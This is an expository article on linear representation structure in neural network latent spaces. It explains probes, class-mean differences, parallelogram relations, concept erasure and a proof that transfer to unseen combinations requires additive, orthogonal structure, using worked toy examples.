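# Linear representation structure in neural network latent spaces

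## Activations, linear probes and summary vectors

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a piece of text, into lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Linear representation structure means simple geometric relations among these points that match properties of the inputs. For example, a flat boundary may separate the points for inputs that have a property from the points for inputs that lack it. Averages of the points may also be related in simple ways. The step from the average for male subjects to the average for female subjects, for instance, may be the same in French text as in English. Researchers use the boundaries to read information out of a network and the averages to change what the network does. The term "linear representation hypothesis" often covers both kinds of structure, although a separating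 boundary does not guarantee simple relations among the averages.

### Activations and layers

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using weights learnt in training, then passes on the result. An input's activation at a layer is the vector of numbers computed for it at that layer, and the layer's latent space is the vector space containing all such activations. In large models this space has thousands of dimensions.

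A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. Every layer computes an update and adds it to this vector. The running vector is called the residual stream, and many studies of language models take their activations from it. "The activation" of a sentence is therefore ambiguous unless both the layer and the token position are specified.

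A small example will serve for the definitions that follow. A network receives pictures of a single figure, which is either a circle or a square and either red or blue. Two binary concepts, shape and colour, give four kinds of input. Many pictures of each kind, with the figure in different sizes and places, produce four clouds of activations. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the layer has only two dimensions and that the clouds have these centres:

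| | circle | square |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 1) | (4, 2) |
| blue | (2, 5) | (5, 6) |

### Linear probes and separability

A linear probe is a classifier or regressor of the form Wz + b, where z is an activation, W a matrix of weights and b a constant. Researchers fit W and b to activations with known labels and leave the network unchanged. For a property with two values, W is a single row of weights w, and the sign of w·z + b determines which value the probe predicts. The points where w·z + b equals zero form a flat boundary between the two predictions, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In the example, the weights (1, 0) and the constant −3 give a probe for shape, which is negative at both circle centres and positive at both square centres. The weights (0, 1) and the constant −3.5 give a probe that separates the two colours in the same way.

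Two sets of activations are linearly separable if a flat boundary can put all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. Here both shape and colour are linearly separable as long as the clouds are narrow. Activations from real networks seldom separate perfectly, so *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition that allows some error. Under this definition, a network linearly represents a feature if some W and b keep the probe's expected loss at or below a chosen number ε. The definition applies to a specific model, layer, feature and input distribution, because changing any of these can change whether it is met.

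### Summary vectors

A probe operates on one activation at a time, whereas a summary vector represents many activations with a single vector. The simplest summary vector is the class mean, the average activation of all inputs of one kind. The four centres in the table are class means. Subtracting one class mean from another gives a difference of means, which is the displacement from one group to the other. The displacement from red circles to red squares is (3, 1).

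A behaviour vector applies the same subtraction to something a model does. For refusal, researchers average the activations on prompts where a language model refuses, average those where it complies, and subtract the second mean from the first. Adding a multiple of the result to new activations, in the hope of more refusals, is an instance of steering. A task vector stands for a task that a prompt demonstrates. To obtain one for translation into French, one can record the activation at the end of many prompts that each show a few English words with their French equivalents, and average. (Some authors give the same name to a difference between the weights of two trained networks, which is another kind of object.)

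Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, found that the difference between just two word vectors is sensitive to the peculiarities of those words, and that the average over several pairs answers analogy questions better. Averaging does not remove everything unwanted, though. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how a direction computed from a finite set of contrasting examples can pick up other factors that occur together with the intended one. In the toy example, if 80% of the red pictures are circles and 80% of the blue ones are squares, the mean over red pictures is (1.6, 1.2) and the mean over blue ones is (4.4, 5.8). Their difference is (2.8, 4.6), whereas the shift from red to blue at a fixed shape is (1, 4). The surplus, (1.8, 0.6), is 0.6 times the shape shift. It disappears when there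 are equal numbers of all four kinds of picture.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows why a probe's weights and a difference of means should not be treated as two estimates of the same direction, even though a program stores both as lists of equal length. Stretching the activation space changes them in opposite ways. If the first coordinate of every activation in the example is doubled, the displacement (3, 1) becomes (6, 1), but a shape probe with weights (1, 0) must change to (0.5, 0) to give the same readings as before. Identifying one with the other requires choosing an inner product, the rule that fixes lengths and angles.

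### The parallelogram

In the table, going from circle to square adds (3, 1) whether the figure is red or blue, and going from red to blue adds (1, 4) whatever the shape. The four class means are the corners of a parallelogram. As an equation, with m for a class mean:

m(red, circle) − m(red, square) − m(blue, circle) + m(blue, square) = 0

This is an affine relation, an equation among vectors in which the coefficients sum to zero. Because of this condition, the relation does not depend on where the origin is. If every point shifts by the same vector t, then t is added twice and subtracted twice, so it cancels. Maps of the form Wx + b are also called affine, and Yao and colleagues note that they preserve affine relations. A probe is such a map, so its average readings on the four classes satisfy the same equation.

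The parallelogram is the smallest case of additive structure, in which the mean activation for a combination of concept values is the sum of one vector per value. For red and blue circles and squares, each of the four means is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. With ten colours and ten shapes, twenty vectors would give a hundred means, and a small share of the combinations would be enough to predict the rest.

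The same geometry prevents a linear probe from reliably detecting some properties. The midpoint between the red circle and the blue square is (3, 3.5), and so is the midpoint between the red square and the blue circle. No line can separate the first pair from the second, because the shared midpoint would have to lie on both sides. A probe for "red circle or blue square" must therefore fail on some inputs, even though the network has all the information. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 case that fits this pattern, in which Nanda and co-workers fitted probes to a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that distinguished black from white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that distinguished "my stone" from "your stone", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99% at the fourth layer. A likely reason for the gap is that whether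 a stone is black depends on both whose it is and which colour that player has, and neither fact determines it alone.

If the mean for blue squares moves from (5, 6) to (9, 4), a vertical line still separates circles from squares and a horizontal line still separates red from blue, so both concepts remain separable as long as the clouds are tight. But the shift from circle to square is now (3, 1) for red figures and (7, −1) for blue ones, so the affine relation fails by (4, −2). The cosine of the angle between the two shifts, known as the parallelism score, is about 0.89, where 1 would mean the same direction.

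### Word vectors

Parallelograms of this kind first drew wide attention in word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector learnt from the words that appear near it in text. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that each relation between words had a characteristic vector offset. In their vectors, "King" − "Man" + "Woman" came out very close to "Queen". They tested this with questions such as "a is to b as c is to what?" and, using offsets, answered almost 40% of the grammatical questions correctly.

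Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, asked what property of a model would produce such offsets, and built one around the answer. Their starting point is a ratio of probabilities. In a large body of text, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" is only 0.085 times as likely, and for "water" and "fashion", which do not distinguish the two, the ratio is near 1. They wanted vector differences to carry these ratios, which leads to the condition

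(w_ice − w_steam) · c_k = log [ P(k | ice) / P(k | steam) ]

for every context word k with context vector c_k. The analogy then has an explanation. If "king" and "queen" differ in their contexts by the same ratios as "man" and "woman", the two difference vectors have the same dot product with every context vector, and if the context vectors span the space the differences must be equal. Trained on 42 billion tokens, the 300-dimensional vectors scored 75.0% on a set of 19,544 analogy questions, the so-called Google test.

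That figure did not hold on a broader test. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, assembled the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 99,200 questions divided equally among 40 relations. GloVe vectors that they trained scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS. Since the vectors are the same, the drop comes from the questions. More than half of the semantic questions in the Google test concern capitals and their countries, a relation that offsets capture well. On BATS, another of their models, derived from word counts, got up to 79% of the country–capital questions right and none of those that pair an animal with its shelter. Accuracy was fairly good on plurals and comparatives but mostly poor on word formation with prefixes and suffixes, where only three of the ten relations reached even 20%.

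Neither number directly measures how closely the word vectors form parallelograms. The standard method computes c − a + b, excludes a, b and c, and picks the remaining word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. It can pick the right word despite a sizeable error in the offset, as long as no other remaining word is closer in angle. A wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors lack the relation, and 28.5% is far above chance for a vocabulary of some 300,000 words. *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, a results page of the Association for Computational Linguistics, notes that methods that learn a relation from a whole set of pairs do considerably better on BATS than methods that use one pair. Training on newer text has made little difference on the older test, where *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025) reports 71.8% for 300-dimensional vectors retrained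 on Wikipedia and news text. These results suggest that constant offsets hold for some relations but are poor approximations for many others.

### Several hypotheses under one name

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread later, with research on the inner workings of language models. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They trace the rise to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which described features of the input as corresponding to directions in a network's activation space. The paper also used small networks to show how a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. This arrangement is known as superposition.

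That formulation does not specify how many features it covers. Lee and colleagues report that Smith split it into a strong and a weak version in 2024. The strong version holds that all features a network uses correspond to linear directions, and the weak version holds that some do. One clear counterexample refutes the strong version, and Lee and colleagues list several, including circular arrangements of the days of the week. Many cases support the weak version, but Lee and colleagues object that it is hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a nonlinear feature was not one of the "some".

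The claim that a direction represents a concept is also ambiguous. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three meanings in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Like the coloured shapes, their example words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" combine two properties, gender and language, and either can change while the other stays fixed.

- On the subspace version, the differences between all pairs that vary only in the concept, such as "queen" − "king" and "reine" − "roi", lie along one common direction.
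- On the measurement version, a linear probe can read the value of the concept.
- On the intervention version, adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone.

The subspace version is a weaker condition than a parallelogram. Park and colleagues require the differences to point the same way but allow them any positive length, so a shape shift of (3, 1) for red and (6, 2) for blue would satisfy their definition but break the affine relation. In practice they estimate the common direction as the mean of the pair differences, which is a summary vector. They also point out that the measurement version can differ from the others. If French text were mostly about men, a probe for language could learn to use gender as a clue, while a direction from matched pairs would not contain it. For the final layer of a language model, they prove that the three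 versions are related through a rescaled dot product called the causal inner product.

Outside that setting, each version of the hypothesis needs its own evidence. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but Lee and colleagues stress that it cannot by itself show that later layers use this information to produce the output. Interventions can test whether they do. Yao and colleagues go further and regard the hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects that can all be true without supporting one another.

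The coloured shapes with the displaced corner satisfy the measurement version for both concepts, but their means satisfy neither the subspace version nor the affine relation. In trained networks, however, separability and structured relations among summary vectors often occur together. The question is which requirements for transfer to new combinations, which training objectives and which properties of the data force the fourth corner to lie at or near the position given by the affine relation.

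## What linear separability implies about averages, and what it does not

Suppose that one flat boundary separates squares from circles, both among the red pictures and among the blue ones. The weight vector w of the corresponding probe stands at right angles to the boundary and is known as its normal. Every square then has w·z + b > 0 and every circle has w·z + b < 0. Averages inherit these inequalities, so for either colour

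w·m(colour, square) + b > 0 > w·m(colour, circle) + b.

Subtracting the right-hand side from the left removes b and leaves

w·[m(colour, square) − m(colour, circle)] > 0.

Each colour's difference of means therefore has a positive dot product with the same vector w. The differences all lie in one half-space, the set of vectors less than 90° from w. Two vectors in this half-space can still point in almost opposite directions if they lie on opposite sides of w, each nearly 90° from it.

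Separability alone implies nothing stronger, because any vectors in the half-space, one for each colour, can be the differences between the class means. To construct an example, we can choose a point on the boundary for each colour and place the two class means on either side of it, each half of that colour's vector away. If the points in each class are close enough to their mean, the boundary separates all squares from all circles.

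A wider margin limits how much the differences between class means can vary in direction, but only gradually. If every class mean lies at least a distance γ from the boundary and no difference is longer than D, the cosine of the angle between each difference and w is at least 2γ/D. Two differences can lie on opposite sides of w, so the cosine between them can be as low as 8γ²/D² − 1. To guarantee a cosine of 0.9 between them, 2γ/D must be at least about 0.97, so each difference must already run almost entirely along w.

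A shared shift does not imply linear separability either. For example, a one-dimensional layer could place red circles at 0, red squares at 1, blue circles at 10 and blue squares at 11. Going from circle to square adds 1 in both colours, and the affine relation 0 − 1 − 10 + 11 = 0 holds exactly, but no single threshold puts all the circles on one side and all the squares on the other. A shared shift only guarantees that the same weights work in every context, and each context may need its own constant b.

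### Two separable concepts without a shared shift

Four class means in two dimensions are enough to show how far apart the differences can be:

| | circle | square |
|---|---|---|
| red | (−1, −5) | (1, −1) |
| blue | (−1, 5) | (1, 1) |

If the clouds are tight, the vertical line through the origin separates the shapes and the horizontal line through it separates the colours. The shift from circle to square is (2, 4) for red figures and (2, −4) for blue ones. Both shifts have a positive dot product with the normal (1, 0), as separability requires, but the cosine between them is −0.6, the lowest possible value for γ = 1 and D² = 20. The combination m(red, circle) − m(red, square) − m(blue, circle) + m(blue, square) would be zero if the four means formed a parallelogram, but here it is (0, −8).

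That vector measures the interaction term, the part of the means that no sum of a colour vector and a shape vector can reproduce. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, write any four such means as

m = r₀ + s·r_S + c·r_C + s·c·r_SC,

where s is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The shift from circle to square is then 2r_S + 2r_SC for red and 2r_S − 2r_SC for blue. In the example r_S is (1, 0) and r_SC is (0, 2), a quarter of the affine combination apart from its sign. The dot product of the two shifts is 4(‖r_S‖² − ‖r_SC‖²), so they point more than 90° apart whenever the interaction is longer than the shared part.

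For the same four points, going from red to blue adds (0, 10) to circles and (0, 2) to squares. These shifts have a cosine of 1, so they satisfy the subspace version of the linear representation hypothesis, but the affine relation fails by as much as before. A cosine of 1 for one concept therefore does not show that the means form a parallelogram or that the other concept has a consistent direction.

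Because the shift from circle to square is not the same for both colours, a probe fitted on one colour can fail on the other. A simple probe for red figures uses the difference of the red means as its weights and puts its boundary halfway between those means, at (0, −3). Its score is 2x + 4(y + 3), which is −10 for the red circle and 10 for the red square. The blue circle scores 30 and the blue square 18. Both blue scores are positive, so the probe classifies every blue figure as a square and gets 50% right if both shapes are equally common.

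Recentring the probe on the midpoint of the blue means, (0, 3), gives scores of 6 for the blue circle and −6 for the blue square, so accuracy falls to 0%. The probe's direction ranks the blue shapes in the wrong order, which the original constant had hidden. A vertical boundary would have worked for both colours, but nothing in the red pictures favours it over the countless other boundaries that also make no errors on them.

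### Measuring transfer and parallelism

Neuroscientists developed two measures for this situation. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) examines when a brain area represents a variable in a form that carries over to new circumstances. Its measure of cross-condition generalisation is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on some experimental conditions and tested on the others, averaged over all ways of choosing the training and test conditions. Ordinary cross-validation instead holds back individual trials but trains on every condition.

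Their parallelism score compares the directions that separate the two values of a variable in different conditions. For shape and two colours, with u for a difference of means, it is

α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖).

When there are more conditions, their members can be paired in several ways, and Bernardi and colleagues report the highest score over these pairings.

They applied both measures to 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of two monkeys. The animals had learnt whether to release or hold a button after each of four images, and which images brought a reward. From time to time these rules switched without warning to a second set. Four images under two sets of rules make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. Linear classifiers could decode almost all 35 divisions from the neurons, but few of them generalised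 to conditions left out of training. Shortly after an image appeared, a classifier could identify the current set of rules from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, while cross-condition generalisation for the same variable was at chance. The counterexample therefore also occurs in real neurons. In these recordings, high cross-condition generalisation always came with high ordinary accuracy.

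Yang and colleagues connect the two measures with a formula. Their probe takes u_red, scaled to length 1, as its weights, and they recentre it on the midpoint of the blue means. The blue means then lie at plus and minus u_blue/2, and their scores are plus and minus ‖u_blue‖α/2. If the blue scores scatter around these values in a bell curve with standard deviation σ_blue, the error rate is approximately

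P(error, red → blue) ≈ Φ(−‖u_blue‖α / (2σ_blue)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. At α = 0 the formula gives 50% errors, and a negative α gives more. For the four points above, with α = −0.6, ‖u_blue‖ = 4.47 and σ_blue = 1, the error rate is 91%. It approaches 100% as the clouds shrink.

Recordings from people appear to show a milder reversal. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a classifier trained to tell left from right using neural activity related to a participant's own position on a screen. It scored 0.73 on activity related to the position of the prey the participant was chasing, but 0.32 on activity related to the position of the prey the participant had not chosen. Guessing would score 0.5, and the paper attributes the below-chance score to an inverted axis.

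The formula also shows that good transfer does not require nearly parallel shifts, because a large distance between the means relative to the noise can make up for a modest α. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) reports an example from Llama and Qwen models. The study turned the monkeys' task into text. Each meaningless word, such as "baf", has the correct answer "left" or "right", and a hidden context reverses all the correct answers. In sessions where the models inferred the reversal after a single error, classifiers decoded the hidden context with an accuracy of 0.862. Accuracy was still 0.850 on words left out of the classifier's training, although the average parallelism score was only 0.495. At that score, the formula gives an error rate of 15% when the means are about 4.2 standard deviations apart. This comparison is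 rough, because the published figures are averages and the classifiers may not have used the difference of means as their weights.

### When a linear predictor can do better than a constant

The half-space argument assumes that the boundary makes no errors, but in real networks the activations of different classes usually overlap. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves a theorem about averages that does not require separability. All classes have the same mean activation if and only if, for every convex loss, no predictor of the form Wz + b achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is convex if its value at the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of its values at those predictions. Squared error and the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers are both convex.

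One direction of the proof follows from the convexity of the loss. Within a class, the average loss is at least the loss at the average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction is W times the class mean, plus b. If the class means are equal, the average prediction is the same for every class, so the predictor does no better than always predicting that value.

For the converse, take two classes with means m₀ and m₁, and let p be the share of the data in class 1. Start from the best constant predictor under cross-entropy and give it a small weight vector w. To first order, the loss changes by −p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)·w. If the means differ, a small step along m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss, so the constant is not the best linear predictor. A logistic probe trained from zero weights and this constant therefore first moves along the difference of means.

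Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Suppose class 1 has the value 1 in three quarters of cases and −3 in the rest, while class 0 has the value −1 in three quarters of cases and 3 in the rest. Both means are zero, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy makes the same prediction for every case. Yet a threshold at zero classifies 75% of cases correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about measures that depend only on how a score ranks the cases.

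Equal means over a whole dataset can also coexist with large differences inside each context. In the four-point example, the second coordinate has a mean of 0 for both circles and squares when the two colours are combined, so using it cannot improve a linear predictor of shape. Among red figures alone, it separates circles at −5 from squares at −1.

He and colleagues found such hidden differences in the activations of four image models on photographs of celebrities. They first applied the method Belrose and colleagues built on their theorem, which alters activations just enough to equalise the class means. Afterwards they could still predict the supposedly erased attribute among pictures that shared another attribute. Equalising the means within each context as well can erase information about the context itself. If circles and squares have equal means within each colour after erasure, the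 overall difference between the shapes' means is (share of squares that are red − share of circles that are red) times the difference between the colours' means. When shape and colour are correlated, this is zero only if the colours have equal means too, and then a linear probe can no longer detect colour either.

### Why a probe points away from the difference of means

By the theorem, the difference of means determines whether a linear probe can work, but a fully trained probe generally points in another direction because its weights also depend on how the activations scatter around their means. For example, suppose two classes have means that differ by d = (2, 3) and share the covariance matrix Σ = diag(1, 9), so that each class has variance 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second.

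Dividing the second coordinate by 3 makes the clouds round and turns the difference between the means from (2, 3) into (2, 1). In round clouds the noise is equal in every direction, so the best weights lie along the difference. In the original coordinates these weights become (2, 1/3), which is Σ⁻¹d. They are about 47° away from the original difference (cosine 0.68). They give little weight to the second coordinate because its noise is 3 times as large as the first's, while its difference in means is only 1.5 times as large. If the classes are equally common and the clouds Gaussian, a probe along the difference of means misclassifies 24% of the activations, while one with weights (2, 1/3) misclassifies 13%.

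The two vectors serve different purposes, and both appear in the erasure method of Belrose and colleagues. For a concept with two values their formula reduces to

r(z) = z − d · [d·Σ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [d·Σ⁻¹d],

where μ is the overall mean. (Their Σ is the covariance of all the data, which gives the same direction Σ⁻¹d as the covariance within the classes.) The fraction reads how much of the concept an activation contains, using the weights of the best probe. The formula then removes that amount along d, the displacement between the class means. In the example above, steering with the probe's weights in place of d would move activations almost entirely along the first coordinate, although the class means lie further apart in the second.

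Scatter can reverse the result of the transfer test on the four coloured shapes. With round clouds, the recentred red probe got every blue figure wrong. If the means stay the same but the clouds are three times as tall as they are wide, and small enough that shapes and colours remain separable, the best red probe has weights proportional to (2, 4/9), or (9, 2). Along these weights the blue square lies 10 units above the blue circle, so the recentred probe classifies the blue figures correctly. The parallelism score is still −0.6, because it depends only on the means. A poor score therefore predicts that a probe along the difference of means will fail, but not whether a probe adapted to the noise will fail.

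### Affine relations rule out labellings

Separability of individual concepts doesn't produce affine relations among class means, but an affine relation does prevent a linear probe from separating some groups of means. Suppose that some class means satisfy an affine relation, with coefficients that sum to zero and are not all zero. Moving the terms with negative coefficients to the other side and dividing both sides by the sum of the positive coefficients shows that a weighted average of one group of means equals a weighted average of another. No flat boundary can separate the two groups, because this shared point would have to lie on both sides.

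Radon's theorem states that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups that no flat boundary separates, because that many points always satisfy at least one affine relation. If the four combinations of red or blue with circle or square form a parallelogram, the two groups are the pairs of opposite corners. No linear probe could therefore detect "red circle or blue square", which is an exclusive-or of color and shape.

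If the class means are affinely independent, meaning that they satisfy no affine relation, then the equations w·m + b = 1 for some of the means and w·m + b = −1 for the rest have a solution however the labels are assigned. Conversely, if a linear probe can separate every possible grouping of a layer's class means, those means satisfy no exact affine relation. With ten colours and ten shapes, additive structure confines the hundred means to at most 18 dimensions. A hundred affinely independent points span 99 dimensions, so additive structure imposes 81 independent relations. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for a hundred means that satisfy none of them.

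An inseparable exclusive-or does not prove that the four means form a parallelogram. The points of the counterexample lie in a plane, so they must satisfy some relation, and it is

m(red, circle) − 5m(red, square) − m(blue, circle) + 5m(blue, square) = 0.

The means lie in a plane, and the coefficients relating them have the same signs as a parallelogram's but different values. Because the signs match, a linear probe cannot separate the exclusive-or grouping, even though the cosine between the shape shifts is −0.6.

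A successful exclusive-or probe is more informative. Suppose all four means lie on the correct side of its boundary, each at least a distance t away. Then the interaction term, which is the sum of one diagonally opposite pair of means minus the sum of the other, must have length at least 4t. This follows from adding the four distances, and the term is zero when the means form a parallelogram. A large exclusive-or margin therefore requires a large interaction term, and a small interaction term may be lost in the noise.

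Both properties can hold approximately at once. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with a square whose corners have moved out of their common plane, so that a linear classifier can separate the corners however they are divided into two groups, while probes for the two original variables still transfer well. Their recordings resembled this arrangement. Averaged over the 35 divisions, accuracy was 0.70 to 0.75 in the three brain areas before an image appeared and 0.88 or 0.89 afterwards. To test whether exact additive structure could explain these accuracies, they simulated conditions at the corners of a box and adjusted its sides to match the measured cross-condition generalisation. The simulated average accuracies were well below the measured ones.

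### Separable by chance

Separability means little when there are few samples and many dimensions. A linear probe in d dimensions has d + 1 adjustable numbers and can fit any labels on up to d + 1 affinely independent activations. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, for example, a probe can separate 4,000 typical activations into two classes even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

Thomas Cover counted in 1965 how this freedom declines as points accumulate. For N points in general position, which means that no unnecessary coincidences such as three points on a line occur, the share of all labellings that a flat boundary can realise is

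[C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)] / 2^(N−1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four points in a plane the share is 7/8, or 14 of the 16 labellings. The two missing ones are the exclusive-or and its reverse when the points form a quadrilateral like those above. The share falls to one half when N reaches 2(d + 1), about 8,200 points for the layer with 4,096 dimensions.

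Testing a probe on new activations can reveal overfitting to individual samples, but it does not remove the problem at the level of class means. Eight kinds of input give eight means, which are almost certain to be affinely independent in a space of a hundred dimensions. If the activations for each kind cluster tightly around their mean, a probe can learn any grouping of the eight kinds and remain accurate on new examples of each.

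Bernardi and colleagues trained a small artificial network on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. There are 35 ways to split these eight digits into two equal groups, and linear classifiers could decode nearly all of them almost perfectly from the network's last hidden layer, which had 100 units. Their average accuracy was 0.96 (chance is 0.5). Only odd–even and large–small, the two splits the network was trained to report, had cross-condition generalisation and parallelism scores significantly above those of random arrangements. Classifier accuracy alone could not be used to distinguish these two splits from the other 33.

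### Constant shifts and affine encodings

Additive structure requires the much stronger condition that each change in a concept adds the same vector in every context. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, by Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), examines what this condition entails when concepts can vary continuously. Let q be the map from concept values c to activations, and suppose that changing the values by δ always adds a vector g(δ) that does not depend on c:

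q(c + δ) = q(c) + g(δ).

Differentiating both sides with respect to c shows that q has the same slope at c + δ as at c. If this holds for every small δ, the slope is the same everywhere, so the encoding is affine, with q(c) = Ac + b for some matrix A and vector b. Conversely, under an affine encoding, changing the concepts by δ always adds Aδ to the activation.

If shifts are constant for only one step size, the representation can still include any pattern that repeats with that step. For example, with a single concept c, the curve q(c) = (c, sin 2πc) moves by exactly (1, 0) whenever c increases by 1, but it is not a straight line. Concepts with only two values have no intermediate points, and constant shifts make their class means additive.

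Joshi and colleagues conclude that defining "linear" as an affine encoding is equivalent to defining it as constant shifts. They start by noting that some work on the linear representation hypothesis reads concepts with linear probes, while other work adds vectors to activations. Their equivalence does not extend to the probes. In the four-point example, the first coordinate is −1 for both circle means and 1 for both square means, so a linear probe can recover the shape of every mean exactly. But the shift from circle to square goes up for red figures and down for blue ones, so it is not constant.

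## Why transfer to unseen combinations requires additive structure

In the four-point example, linear boundaries separate both shape and colour even though the class means violate the affine relation. But finding those boundaries may require examples of all four combinations, and real training data seldom cover every combination. Ten properties with two values each already have 1,024 combinations. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved that, under strict conditions, probes trained on some combinations work on all of them only if the activations have additive structure and the shifts for different concepts are at right angles.

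### The grid and the three requirements

The theorem concerns k concepts with two values each. Their 2^k combinations form a grid. A fixed network maps each combination c to a single activation z(c), so z(c) takes the place of the class mean. For each concept, gradient descent on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) fits a linear probe to a training set T that contains only part of the grid.

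The theorem holds under either of two rules for choosing T:

- T is any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is one more than half the grid.
- T consists of one combination and the k others that differ from it in exactly one concept.

For ten concepts, T has 513 combinations under the first rule and 11 under the second. For two concepts the rules coincide, and T can be any three of the four combinations.

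Uselis and colleagues then impose three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination, some region of the latent space makes the probes jointly predict it.
- Transferability: probes trained on any permitted T classify every combination in the grid correctly.
- Stability: probes trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, but divisibility matters separately because it limits how few dimensions the layer can have.

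If all three requirements hold, there are vectors u such that

z(c) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k),

[u_i(1) − u_i(0)] · [u_j(1) − u_j(0)] = 0 for any two different concepts i and j.

The first line is additive structure. Together, the two lines imply that the activations for two concepts are the corners of a rectangle, and those for k concepts are the corners of a k-dimensional box. For ten concepts, one corner and ten shifts therefore determine all 1,024 activations. The shifts are unique, but the vectors u are not, because adding the same vector to both colour vectors and subtracting it from both shape vectors leaves every sum unchanged.

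### From stable transfer to constant shifts

Many flat boundaries can separate the same training activations, and the proof depends on which one gradient descent finds. Soudry and co-workers showed that, on separable data, the weights converge in direction to those of the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training activation. If we form the set of all weighted averages of the activations in each class, this boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the shortest segment between the two sets. The training activations closest to the boundary are called support vectors.

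On separable data, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so their norm never converges and every predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. The proof therefore applies stability to the maximum-margin probe, scaled so that support vectors score 1 or −1. If w is this probe's weight vector, the shortest segment is s = 2w/‖w‖².

In the shape and colour example, one permitted training set for the shape probe contains the red square and both circles. The red square is the only square in this set, so it must be a support vector and scores exactly 1. Each of the other combinations is likewise the only example of its shape in some permitted set. By stability, the shape probe is the same for all of these sets. (Agreement on the four activations is enough, because maximum-margin weights are always combinations of differences between training activations.) Both squares therefore score 1 and both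 circles −1, which makes every training activation a support vector. Likewise, the colour probe, with weights v, gives 1 for both red figures and −1 for both blue ones.

It remains to show that the shortest segment joins two figures of the same colour. In the training set with one square, the segment runs from the red square to some weighted average of the two circles:

z(red, square) − s = (1 − λ) z(red, circle) + λ z(blue, circle), with λ between 0 and 1.

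The colour probe gives 1 − v·s for the left side and (1 − λ) − λ = 1 − 2λ for the right, so v·s = 2λ. Now train on the red circle and both squares. The circle is alone this time, and

z(red, circle) + s = (1 − γ) z(red, square) + γ z(blue, square), with γ between 0 and 1.

The same calculation gives v·s = −2γ. Since neither λ nor γ can be negative, both are zero, and the first equation becomes z(red, square) − z(red, circle) = s. Starting from the blue figures gives z(blue, square) − z(blue, circle) = s, with the same s because the probe is the same. The shift from circle to square is therefore the same for both colours. By the same argument, the colour shift is 2v/‖v‖². Since v·s = 0, the two shifts are at right angles.

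With more concepts, the far end of the segment could be an average of many activations. Repeating the calculation with the probe for each of the other concepts eliminates all of those activations except the one that differs only in shape. Uselis and colleagues write out the proof only for the second rule, but it carries over to the first because a set containing one square and all 2^(k−1) circles has exactly the permitted size.

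### Why a box is also sufficient

The converse holds too. Suppose the activations form a box and none of the shifts is zero. The difference between any weighted average of squares and any weighted average of circles is the shape shift plus some multiples of the other shifts. Since the other shifts are perpendicular to the shape shift, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖difference‖² = ‖shape shift‖² + ‖the rest‖².

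The shortest segment is therefore the shape shift, and any two activations that differ only in shape are exactly this far apart. A training set that contains one such pair produces the same shape probe as the full grid.

For each concept, every permitted set contains a pair of combinations that differ only in that concept. Under the second rule, this is true by construction. Under the first, take shape as an example. The grid splits into 2^(k−1) pairs that differ only in shape, so a set with 2^(k−1) + 1 members must contain both members of at least one pair. The probes are therefore identical for all permitted sets and correct on the whole grid.

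### Three arrangements tested by hand

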